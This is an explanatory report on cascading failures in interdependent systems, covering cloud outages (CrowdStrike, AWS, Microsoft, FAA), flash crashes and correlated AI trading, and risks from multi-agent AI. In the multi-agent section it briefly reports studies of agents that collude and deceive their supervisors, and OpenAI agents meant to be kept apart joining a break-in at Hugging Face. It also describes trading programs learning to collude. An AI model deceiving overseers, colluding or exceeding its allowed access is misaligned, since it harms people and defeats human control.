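Two sturdy systems can become fragile when they are connected. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models pairs of networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it and run on its electricity. Each node works only while its one partner in the other network works and it stays connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes cuts others off. Their partners then fail too, which cuts off more nodes in the other network.

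Suppose each node has four links on average within its own network. In a single network, the connected core shrinks gradually and disappears once random failures have removed three-quarters of the nodes. A pair of interdependent networks collapses once random failures have removed about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it, practically none do, so the size of the working core gives little warning of the collapse.

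In this model, collapse is always sudden, but a small loss causes it only if the networks are sparsely connected. A pair of networks collapses when the share of nodes that survive the initial failure falls below 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node. With an average of 2.5 links, losing 2% of the nodes destroys both networks, whereas a single network would survive until it had lost 60%. With an average of ten links, the pair survives the loss of up to three-quarters of its nodes.

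Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the nodes with unusually many links, protect a single network against random failures but make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. In a pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. This is a concern for the internet, where a few cloud companies serve as hubs for thousands of others. But the model has no operators, batteries or manual controls, and it links nodes at random, whereas engineers choose their connections. It shows that interdependence can make a collapse sudden, but not how close any real system is to one.

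### One update, eight million machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers an update describing new patterns of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the software to examine 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing input crashed the computer. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to look there.

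CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Some computers could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file, so people had to use a workaround. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), customers and partners worked around the clock with the company's staff and got many systems running again within hours. Bringing roughly 99% of the affected software back online took ten days.

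Most of these computers failed because they had all received the same file, not because one brought down the next. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A low *k* offers little protection against it, since the damage starts with millions of failures instead of one.

CrowdStrike had not released this type of content in stages, so there was no slack in the time between the update's release and its arrival everywhere. The company now tries each such update on a small group of machines and waits for results before moving on to larger groups. It also gives customers more control over when they receive updates. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the computers that crashed and waited for results, the update would have crashed about 80,000 machines instead of eight million.

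### A fault that outlived its repair

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had an outage of fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the program that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

One part of that program regularly draws up a new list of addresses, and three copies of another part independently put the latest list into effect. That night, one copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a second copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its own outdated one, which the second copy deleted. The database now had no addresses, so nothing could connect to it, and the automation could not correct the error.

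AWS ran three copies of the program to make it more reliable, but the fault could occur only because more than one copy was running. Perrow's entry cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in the US nuclear weapons system and argued that redundancy can do more harm than good.

Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand after two hours and 37 minutes. The other twelve hours of the outage came from failures that had already spread. The programs that manage AWS's physical servers hold temporary leases on them, which they renew through the database. Many of these leases had lapsed. When the database returned, the programs tried to renew so many at once that leases expired again before the work finished. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, so engineers tried several remedies before finding that limiting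 new requests and restarting some machines worked.

New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network connections. Automatic health checks followed their local rules correctly but failed on healthy machines, and the system as a whole got worse as it repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic removal. The episode illustrates a dilemma that Perrow saw in risky systems. Tight coupling requires central control, because only someone with a view of the whole can respond quickly enough, but complexity requires local control, because only people close to a fault can make sense of it.

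The outage also broke some of the internal tools engineers needed for the repair, and they had to fix those before they could continue. Customers could not open support requests for nearly three hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. But the system had some slack, because virtual machines that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them.

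AWS turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove at once. It planned to test how its server-management programs recover from a failure, because its engineers knew how to start those programs but had never practised restarting them with so much work waiting.

### Nine outages in six days

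*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages at large American organisations between 12 and 17 November 2026. Reporters linked none of them to a cyberattack. The first hit Microsoft 365, the company's email and office software. Microsoft (2026) found a hidden defect in the servers that route traffic to its email service. The defect caused no trouble until planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft can normally handle all three together, but this time servers stopped responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic to other servers.

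At the worst point of Microsoft's global Outlook outage, more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, attributes this to lock contention, in which tasks must wait for one another because they need something only one can use at a time. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that email was down for almost 24 hours before Microsoft restored it, but no messages were lost. The system lacked the spare capacity to absorb a defect that nobody knew about.

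Staged rollout would probably not have prevented this outage. Spiker reports that Microsoft began releasing the defective change in July and ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, while Microsoft's tests had focused on less powerful ones. Releasing software in stages catches faults that appear quickly, but can miss those that appear only under a rare combination of conditions.

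On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States after its communications network became overloaded. The leading hypothesis, according to Hochstein, is that a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, set off about a thousand connection attempts every four to five seconds. Airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights, according to *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026). Four days later, the FAA had stopped installing such routers but had not yet established the root cause, according to *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (ABC News, 2026). The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes stopping departures as a precaution. People could still stop the system safely, but only with heavy disruption to flights.

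The same day, the payroll company Workday went down because its disaster-recovery site, which exists to take over after a failure, unexpectedly changed data in the live system.

Several officials and executives blamed AI indirectly. They said AI models were finding security flaws so quickly that organisations rushed to repair them, and some repairs broke something else. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some of the failures to such patches. But *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (Crosscheck, 2026) found that the original report relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations.

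Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later attributed recent banking glitches to security updates made in response to AI. In Hochstein's list, however, only the outage at the National Security Agency is specifically linked to patching. The explanation is plausible for that agency and some banks, but unsupported for Microsoft and the FAA.

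When AI finds flaws faster than people can test the repairs, operators must either leave a known flaw unfixed or install a patch they barely understand. This removes slack from the system even if AI doesn't run any part of it.

JPMorgan Chase's fault delayed payments involving other banks, but the nine outages did not cause a general breakdown. Failures also stayed isolated in 2000, when many people had feared that computers would misread the date, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. But organisations had spent years preparing for that date and were watching for trouble. They had not prepared this way for the 2026 outages, which are therefore somewhat better evidence that the connections between organisations still have slack.

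### What the remedies cost

Each way of adding slack has a drawback. Releasing an update in five stages, one a day, leaves the last group of machines without it for four days. Staging is usually a sensible precaution for a new feature, but if the update repairs a security flaw, attackers may use those days to exploit it. CrowdStrike had designed its fast updates to keep up with new attacks.

A fallback system needs enough spare capacity for the work it may have to take over. If three equal suppliers share a market and one fails, the other two can take on all its customers only if each normally runs at no more than two-thirds of capacity. Companies also need to practise using the fallback without letting it interfere with the live system the way Workday's did.

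Buying from several suppliers helps only if they fail independently. Suppose two suppliers are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause they share, that rises to about nine and a half hours. Shared causes can be hard to see. During the AWS outage, some customers in every region lost access to a data-analysis service because it checked user identities through Northern Virginia. InfoQ (2025) describes how the outage revived arguments among engineers about spreading systems across regions or leaving the public cloud altogether.

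Companies also have too little reason to pay for slack, because much of the loss from an outage falls on others. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, an outage as long as AWS's would cost a business about $27 million. If a company expects one every ten years, it could justify spending up to $2.7 million a year to prevent it. This calculation leaves out the losses of passengers who miss flights and workers whose wages arrive late. Perrow called shifting such losses onto the public the "socialization of risk".

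### What AI agents change

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines what happens when many AI agents affect one another. Some of the dangers resemble those in any large organisation, which can limit what each agent may do and require separate approval for important actions. Others arise because agents differ from human staff in ways that existing safeguards do not account for.

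Agents work so fast that a failure can pass through several of them before a person reads the first alert. This makes their work tightly coupled, even if the same work was loosely coupled when people did it. A clerk who receives an absurd order from another department may call to ask about it, and the delay gives both departments time to find the mistake. An agent could also stop and ask, but only if its developers built in the pause and its owner accepted the delay.

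Agents also share flaws, because companies run many copies of the same design. Suppose that 100 companies each use an agent that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails on a typical day, and the other 99 companies can help. If all the agents run on one model and fail because of the same flaw, they all fail on the same day. The average number of failures is the same, but when the agents all fail together, no company has a working one to take over the work.

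The hardest failures to prevent come from interactions that nobody designed. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A company that runs all the agents can change or stop any of them. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on common rules, but none can control the others' agents. On the open internet, there may be no one with authority over the whole system. Investigators may also struggle to establish who caused a failure, since each agent could have responded reasonably to what it received from the others.

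*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional failure of this kind in 2028, in which every AI agent does its job. A small bug disables a major internet provider, so its customers' agents rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud companies treat the flood of requests as a possible attack and lock new customers out. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. Microsoft's real outage began in a similar way, when an automatic system moved traffic from failing servers to others that could not handle it.

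The essay draws on a 2025 survey of multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The studies in the survey describe agents that collude, deceive the people supervising them, exploit one another and enter arms races. They show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur among the agents that companies use every day. METR found that hundreds of OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

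Most companies had not yet built the systems these warnings describe. In interviews with Australian and other firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents across business functions. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks and strict limits, and often only one was active at a time. Coding was an exception, because one agent may divide a job among several others. Consumers, who need no approval from a risk department, were starting to send more independent agents to companies' websites.

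AI could also make cascades smaller. An agent that monitors thousands of services might find a cause in seconds, where AWS's engineers needed 50 minutes, and could test far more combinations of traffic and hardware than Microsoft did. But the agent has to keep working during the outage. Haranas reports that the Microsoft failure affected OpenAI and Anthropic, along with police departments and schools. Anthropic's services had problems the next day. A company that relies on an AI model to repair its cloud should know whether the model runs on that cloud.

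### A crash is not a takeoff

Cascades and takeoffs can follow the same mathematics, with a threshold at 1. But a cascade destroys capacity, so it runs out of systems to disable, whereas each gain in a takeoff adds capacity that helps produce the next. The AWS outage, for example, left no system able to do more than it could the day before.

The frequency of outages is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI is progressing. A large enough crash would slow a takeoff, since AI laboratories need the same cloud services, electricity and payment systems as everyone else. Rapid progress could still cause more crashes if companies released more software and had less time to test it.

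A crash leads to lasting loss of control only if, among other things, people depend on the failed system so heavily that they cannot wait for its repair. Recent outages stopped flights, payroll and email within minutes, which shows that this dependence is widespread. But most services returned within a day or two, so these outages do not show how a country would cope with several weeks without payments or power.

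People must also have no way of restoring the system or doing its work themselves. The evidence so far suggests that they do have ways. CrowdStrike's customers repaired their computers by hand, and AWS's engineers improvised when they had no procedure. The condition could become more realistic if repair tools increasingly depended on the systems they repair, or if competition led companies to dismiss the staff who knew how to work without those systems.

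Frequent crashes could also add up to a lasting loss. If each crash takes ten days to repair, one every two weeks leaves four days to recover before the next, but with one every week, the damage accumulates. The outages of November 2026 came close together but affected different organisations, and each repaired its own.

A single crash is more likely to cause a permanent loss if an automated system gains power during the disorder and keeps it. This could happen even if the system isn't hostile. Managers in a hurry might give agents wider powers to speed up repairs, and later find that nobody can do the work without them. This condition has the least support of all. None of the operators' accounts describes a system that had wider powers after an outage, and both AWS and the FAA responded by stopping the automation or equipment they suspected.

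## Correlated behaviour: automated trading and AI agents in financial markets

Financial markets have the longest record of automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Exchanges record every order and its time, so investigators can reconstruct a crash second by second. In some crashes, every program followed its owner's instructions.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

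On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary that TraderPlanet reproduces. The futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their chairs presented the staffs' joint findings that October in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010).

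Markets had been nervous all day. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), commenting on the findings in *Crash Cart*, blames bad economic news from Europe and notes that liquidity (the ease of buying or selling without moving the price much) was drying up by mid-afternoon.

At 2.32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the company used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price.

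High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms try not to hold large positions for long, so by 2.41 they were selling too. Their trades with one another raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster, although few buyers meant to keep the contracts.

A simplified calculation shows how this feedback could grow. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute. That contract adds *m* to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts in the next minute. If *m* is 5, the effect fades. If *m* is above about 11, the program's own sales alone make it sell faster and faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

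By then, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their value that morning. The price had fallen about 3% in four minutes, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. New buyers placed orders during the pause, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

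The fund's program went on selling until 2.51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 after it, while prices were rising. So the order caused a crash when other traders had withdrawn faster than new buyers could arrive, but an order of that size did not have to cause one.

The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved suddenly, so that staff could check whether the data was correct. Each pause was sensible on its own, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. The only remaining offers were placeholder prices that firms had never expected anyone to accept, so some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because they had been made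 at prices at least 60% away from earlier values, but they did not cancel sales made at half the earlier price.

Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", and later events support that view. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market on the day of the crash and on other days by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, though researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

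### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, had a different kind of failure on 1 August 2012. The firm had installed new software on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the new orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a later software change had disconnected it from the count of shares traded.

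According to the SEC's order against Knight, the system sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. This led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order. Knight lost over $460 million.

People were present throughout, but Knight's engineers made the problem worse when they suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not act on them.

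The episode hurt Knight far more than it hurt the market. Other traders carried on, and share prices overall barely moved, so a rule that halts the whole market after a large fall would not have helped. Knight needed its own limit, such as an automatic stop once losses reached $20 million, which at its average rate of loss would have ended the episode within about two minutes. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and fined it $12 million, in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Investors rescued Knight within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

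The flash crash spread through the whole market, but buyers returned during a five-second pause in trading, and most prices recovered within half an hour. Knight's failure stayed inside one company and lasted longer because no automatic rule stopped it. Most of its trades were not cancelled.

### Acting alike without a plan

Correlated behaviour occurs when many systems act alike at the same moment because they share models, data or rules. The systems don't need to communicate or know about one another. In collusion, by contrast, traders coordinate for joint profit, and each benefits when the others cooperate. When many investors sell at once because their programs follow the same rule, each would be better off if the others did not sell.

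Correlated behaviour can cause a crash even among investors who owe one another nothing, so it also differs from debt contagion, in which a borrower's failure leaves its lenders unable to repay their own debts. The two often occur together, because investors who bought with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, and their losses then reach their lenders.

A common rule for limiting risk shows how individually sensible decisions can add up to a crash. Suppose an investor normally keeps 60% of her savings in shares and uses a trading program to keep her savings from fluctuating by more than 12% a year. If market turbulence raises the fluctuation to 18%, the program cuts her shares to 40% of her savings. This protects her, and her sale is too small to affect the price. But if programs holding a tenth of the market do the same on the same day, their sales push prices down and make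 the market more turbulent, so the programs sell again.

The strength of this feedback determines how far prices fall. If each 1% fall triggers sales that push prices down a further *k*%, the falls add up as failures do in the model of software cascades, so an initial 4% fall grows to 8% when *k* is 0.5 and to 20% when *k* is 0.8. In the simplest version, *k* is proportional to the share of the market that follows the rule, so a rule that is harmless when few investors follow it can become dangerous as more adopt it.

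Correlated selling happened long before AI. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that in October 1987 investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion in "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling by formula as prices fell. On 19 October, the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%. In August 2007, funds that had chosen their shares using similar statistical methods all sold at once. More recently, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), hedge funds following similar strategies cut their holdings, which appears to have added to the rise in French government borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited.

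AI agents could make investors behave more alike because so many people use the same few models. Kohli cites figures that put one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use at 80.5% in September 2026. Models from different companies also tend to agree. Kohli reports that Ross and colleagues had language models trade in a simulated market and found that the models' behaviour was correlated, more strongly so among more capable models.

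### A simulated market with AI-managed savings

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a model of a market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. The model uses 8,312 days of actual returns from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Each agent forms a view of the shares, adjusts its client's portfolio, checks the risk every day and trades at once. Half of the agents cut their holdings when markets become turbulent, and three in ten halve them when the client has lost more than 15%. Their trades move prices, which affects every agent's next risk check.

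Kohli measures how alike the agents are by calculating how many independent investors would produce equally variable combined opinions. For *N* agents whose views have an average correlation of ρ (rho), this number is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as *N* grows. Kohli puts ρ at about 0.49 for today's chatbot market, so even ten million clients would have only as much variety of opinion as about two independent investors. If clients were spread evenly across very many providers, the figure would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still produce many of the same views.

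In the simulation, such uniform opinions mostly did not cause crashes. Agents usually sold one share to buy another they liked, so their shared opinions caused crowding in particular shares without much selling of the market as a whole. The agents caused market-wide falls when their automatic risk rules made them all sell at once, and this happened whether their clients used one provider or many.

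Kohli mainly measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the index down over five days on the worst 1% of occasions. This fall was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. Raising the agents' share fifteenfold therefore made the worst falls about three and a half times as large. In the model, as in studies of real trading, four times as much selling moves the price only about twice as far, which prevents runaway cascades. The falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older type of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month.

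The simulated agents barely changed the market's ordinary price fluctuations. Yearly volatility, the usual measure of these, was 19.5% without the agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have seen no warning.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding a tenth of the market. In the 2020 replay, the market fell 8.6 percentage points further than the actual 39.7%. In the slower crisis of 2008, the fall was 1.5 points smaller, because the agents sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom. Such agents seem most dangerous in sudden falls, when everyone's risk rule responds in the same few days.

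### Which remedies worked

Kohli then tested ways of making the agents less alike, using the same simulated clients and price histories each time. The table shows how each method changed the worst 1% of five-day falls when agents held 5% of the market.

| Change to the agents | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly over ten AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Make advice much more personal | +6% (±3) |
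| Add strong random noise to each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Cap agents' trading once it exceeds a fifth of daily volume | −35% (±4) |
| Give agents different risk thresholds | −52% (±6) |
| Combine slower trades, the cap and different thresholds | −63% (±4) |

The remedies that worked keep agents from acting at the same moment, and combining them had no measurable cost to clients. Those that failed all act on agents' opinions. Random noise, for example, made agents trade so often that it cost clients the equivalent of 2.3% a year. Which remedy works best depends on the agents' risk rule. Giving agents different thresholds reduced the worst falls by 65% when every agent responded to turbulence, but had no clear effect when every agent responded to losses. Slower trading worked better in that case.

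The finding that several providers are no safer than one does not hold when only one provider makes a mistake. When Kohli gave every agent of a single provider falsely pessimistic information, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. The main result also depends on agents keeping most clients' savings in shares and changing only which shares they hold. If a popular model began advising everyone to leave the stock market, that advice would cause the kind of selling that Kohli attributes to risk rules.

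The simulated agents follow fixed formulas and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out bonds and the professional traders who might buy when they see agents selling, or sell ahead of them. No one has data on real AI-managed savings at this scale yet, so the percentages are weaker evidence than the contrast between the remedies. That contrast held under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, in which the combination reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70%.

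### Speculators who plan ahead

AI traders might also coordinate to manipulate other investors. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research by the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could do this to positive-feedback investors, often called trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

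The basic manoeuvre is older than AI. In a hypothetical example, a share trades at $100, and speculators learn that it is worth $105. If they compete, they buy until the price reaches $105 and then stop. If they plan further ahead, they keep buying, because the rising price will attract trend-followers, who may push it to $115. The speculators then sell to them. When the price returns to $105, the trend-followers bear the loss, and their selling may push the price lower still.

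The plan works only if the speculators don't sell too soon. A single large trader can manage this, but when there are several, each is tempted to sell first and ruin the plan for the others. Successful coordination between them would make such price swings more likely. In an earlier study with Yan Ji, Dou and Goldstein found that simulated trading programs could learn to collude without any agreement or messages between them. This is a problem for laws against market manipulation, which usually require proof of intent.

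Correlated AI advisers could be ideal targets for speculators. Kohli reports that Chen and colleagues found that language models' forecasts of share returns extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do. If millions of clients follow such advice, they become trend-followers, and speculators can predict when they will buy. Uniform behaviour among one group of agents would then give another group an opportunity to collude. The mechanism is sound in theory, but Dou and Goldstein's result concerns what such speculators could do, not whether they already do it.

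### Bank runs within minutes

Correlated withdrawals can be worse than correlated trading, because a bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot recover the money immediately. If enough customers withdraw, those who wait may lose money, so even customers who trust the bank have a reason to join the run. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster told US regulators that with AI agents the bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours, according to Banking Dive.

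Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, examined this danger in a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) summarises his argument that agents could watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits very quickly. If many did so together, a run could develop in minutes. Barr was describing a possible future event, but large banks have already told him that software agents are trying to act inside customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot always verify whether the customer agreed.

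As early as February 2025, Barr warned about herding in markets, in which investors all move the same way, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he was concerned about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. The safeguards he wants include proof that a customer has consented to each specific action and technical limits on what agents can do, according to now Finance (2026), a Hong Kong news service. It also reports that about 87% of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a major risk to financial stability.

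Other specialists think such runs are unlikely soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical obstacles and the inertia of depositors, who rarely move their money. The technical obstacles are a persuasive argument for now, since an agent needs access to an account at each bank. Inertia is less reassuring, because agents could remove it. A customer with $10,000 in an account that pays 0.5% would gain $350 a year by moving the money to one that pays 4%, and an agent with permission could move it overnight.

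Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each US bank, which removes most households' reason to flee a failing bank, but they can still gain by moving their money to a bank that pays a higher rate. Banks rely on most deposits staying put, so thousands of AI agents that each move a customer's savings to earn a few hundred dollars more in interest could weaken a previously sound bank. Delaying large transfers by a day would give banks and regulators time to respond, but customers sometimes need their money urgently, and a bank that suddenly introduced a delay might frighten its other customers.

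### What central banks expect

The Bank of England's concern has grown over the past two years. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, pointed out in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms' collective behaviour can create risks even when each firm is well managed. That October, committee member Jonathan Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* reported Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten liquidity.

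In its November Financial Stability Report, the committee noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and what groups of them do together. It found that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between financial firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information. But the committee also found that the UK financial system had been resilient through a volatile period.

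In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, gave the fullest account of the Bank's thinking in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She wants regulators to ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She doubts that a person can realistically approve every action an agent takes. The flash crash supports her doubt, since its worst 15 seconds would have been over before anyone could read an alert.

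Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Using it would require identifying which trades came from AI agents, and exchanges cannot always do this. Kohli suggests a partial solution in which each investment platform would add up its agents' trades, and an encrypted calculation would combine the totals without revealing any client's or company's figures. In simulations with ten million clients, a trading cap based on these totals worked as well as one based on exact figures, even though the totals were made slightly imprecise to protect privacy.

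Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026) rejected this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was planning tests focused on herding. The Bank is working on these simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. In the United States, *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier urged bank regulators to act on the risks early.

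So far, these are warnings about agents that firms have barely begun to use for trading. No central bank has attributed a market crash or a bank run to AI agents.

### Why markets have coped

People who are less worried can point to a long record of fixes to market rules. A circuit breaker automatically halts activity that passes a set limit. In 2010, the circuit breaker for the whole US market took effect only after a fall of at least 10%, which the flash crash did not quite reach. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7%. A fall of 7% or 13% now halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Exchanges also keep each share's price within a band around its recent average and have banned the placeholder prices that produced one-cent trades.

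The new rules were seriously tested in March 2020, when the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Prices often fell further afterwards, but investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less during a pandemic. A circuit breaker can stop a fall in which selling triggers more selling, but it can't keep prices from falling in response to bad news.

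Automation also lowers the everyday cost of trading. Programs can compare prices across exchanges and update their offers constantly, which narrows the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found in 2011 that automated trading had narrowed this gap on the New York Stock Exchange, especially for shares in large companies. Automated trading firms may withdraw in a crisis, but most people trade on ordinary days and still benefit. Slower trading would lose some of this benefit, though not necessarily much. In Kohli's model, spreading trades over five days saved clients money.

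Badly designed trading halts can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading across the market after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. As the market neared the limit, investors rushed to sell because they feared being locked in. The authorities suspended the rule after it closed the market twice in four days. In Kohli's simulation, the tightest trading cap cut the worst falls by 59% but restricted agents on more than half of all days, which is probably too often for an emergency measure.

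### Sectors without an exchange

The record justifies some confidence about stock markets. It may not justify the same confidence elsewhere, because several of the conditions that made recovery possible in 2010 are unusual.

An exchange can stop all trading in a contract because every trade passes through its computers. A five-second pause does little harm, since hardly anyone needs to trade that quickly. The exchange can also cancel the worst trades that evening because it has a full record and both parties are its customers. Few other automated sectors have all these advantages.

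| System | Who can stop all of it | Harm from an hour's stop | What people can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on one exchange | The exchange, automatically | Usually small | Erroneous trades |
| Bank deposits | Regulators, bank by bank | People and firms cannot pay | Some transfers |
| A large cloud service | Its operator | Many other services fail | Faulty software, but not missed work |
| An electricity grid | Its operator | Severe | Very little |
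| AI agents on the open internet | No one | Depends on what relies on them | Depends on each action |

Markets also have a natural source of recovery, because crashes attract buyers. When a sound company's shares fall by half for no reason, anyone who buys them can expect a profit, and this buying helps to end the crash. An overloaded computer service tends to get worse instead, because users whose requests fail tend to try again and add to the load. Bank runs also feed themselves, since depositors who see others withdrawing their money have a reason to withdraw their own.

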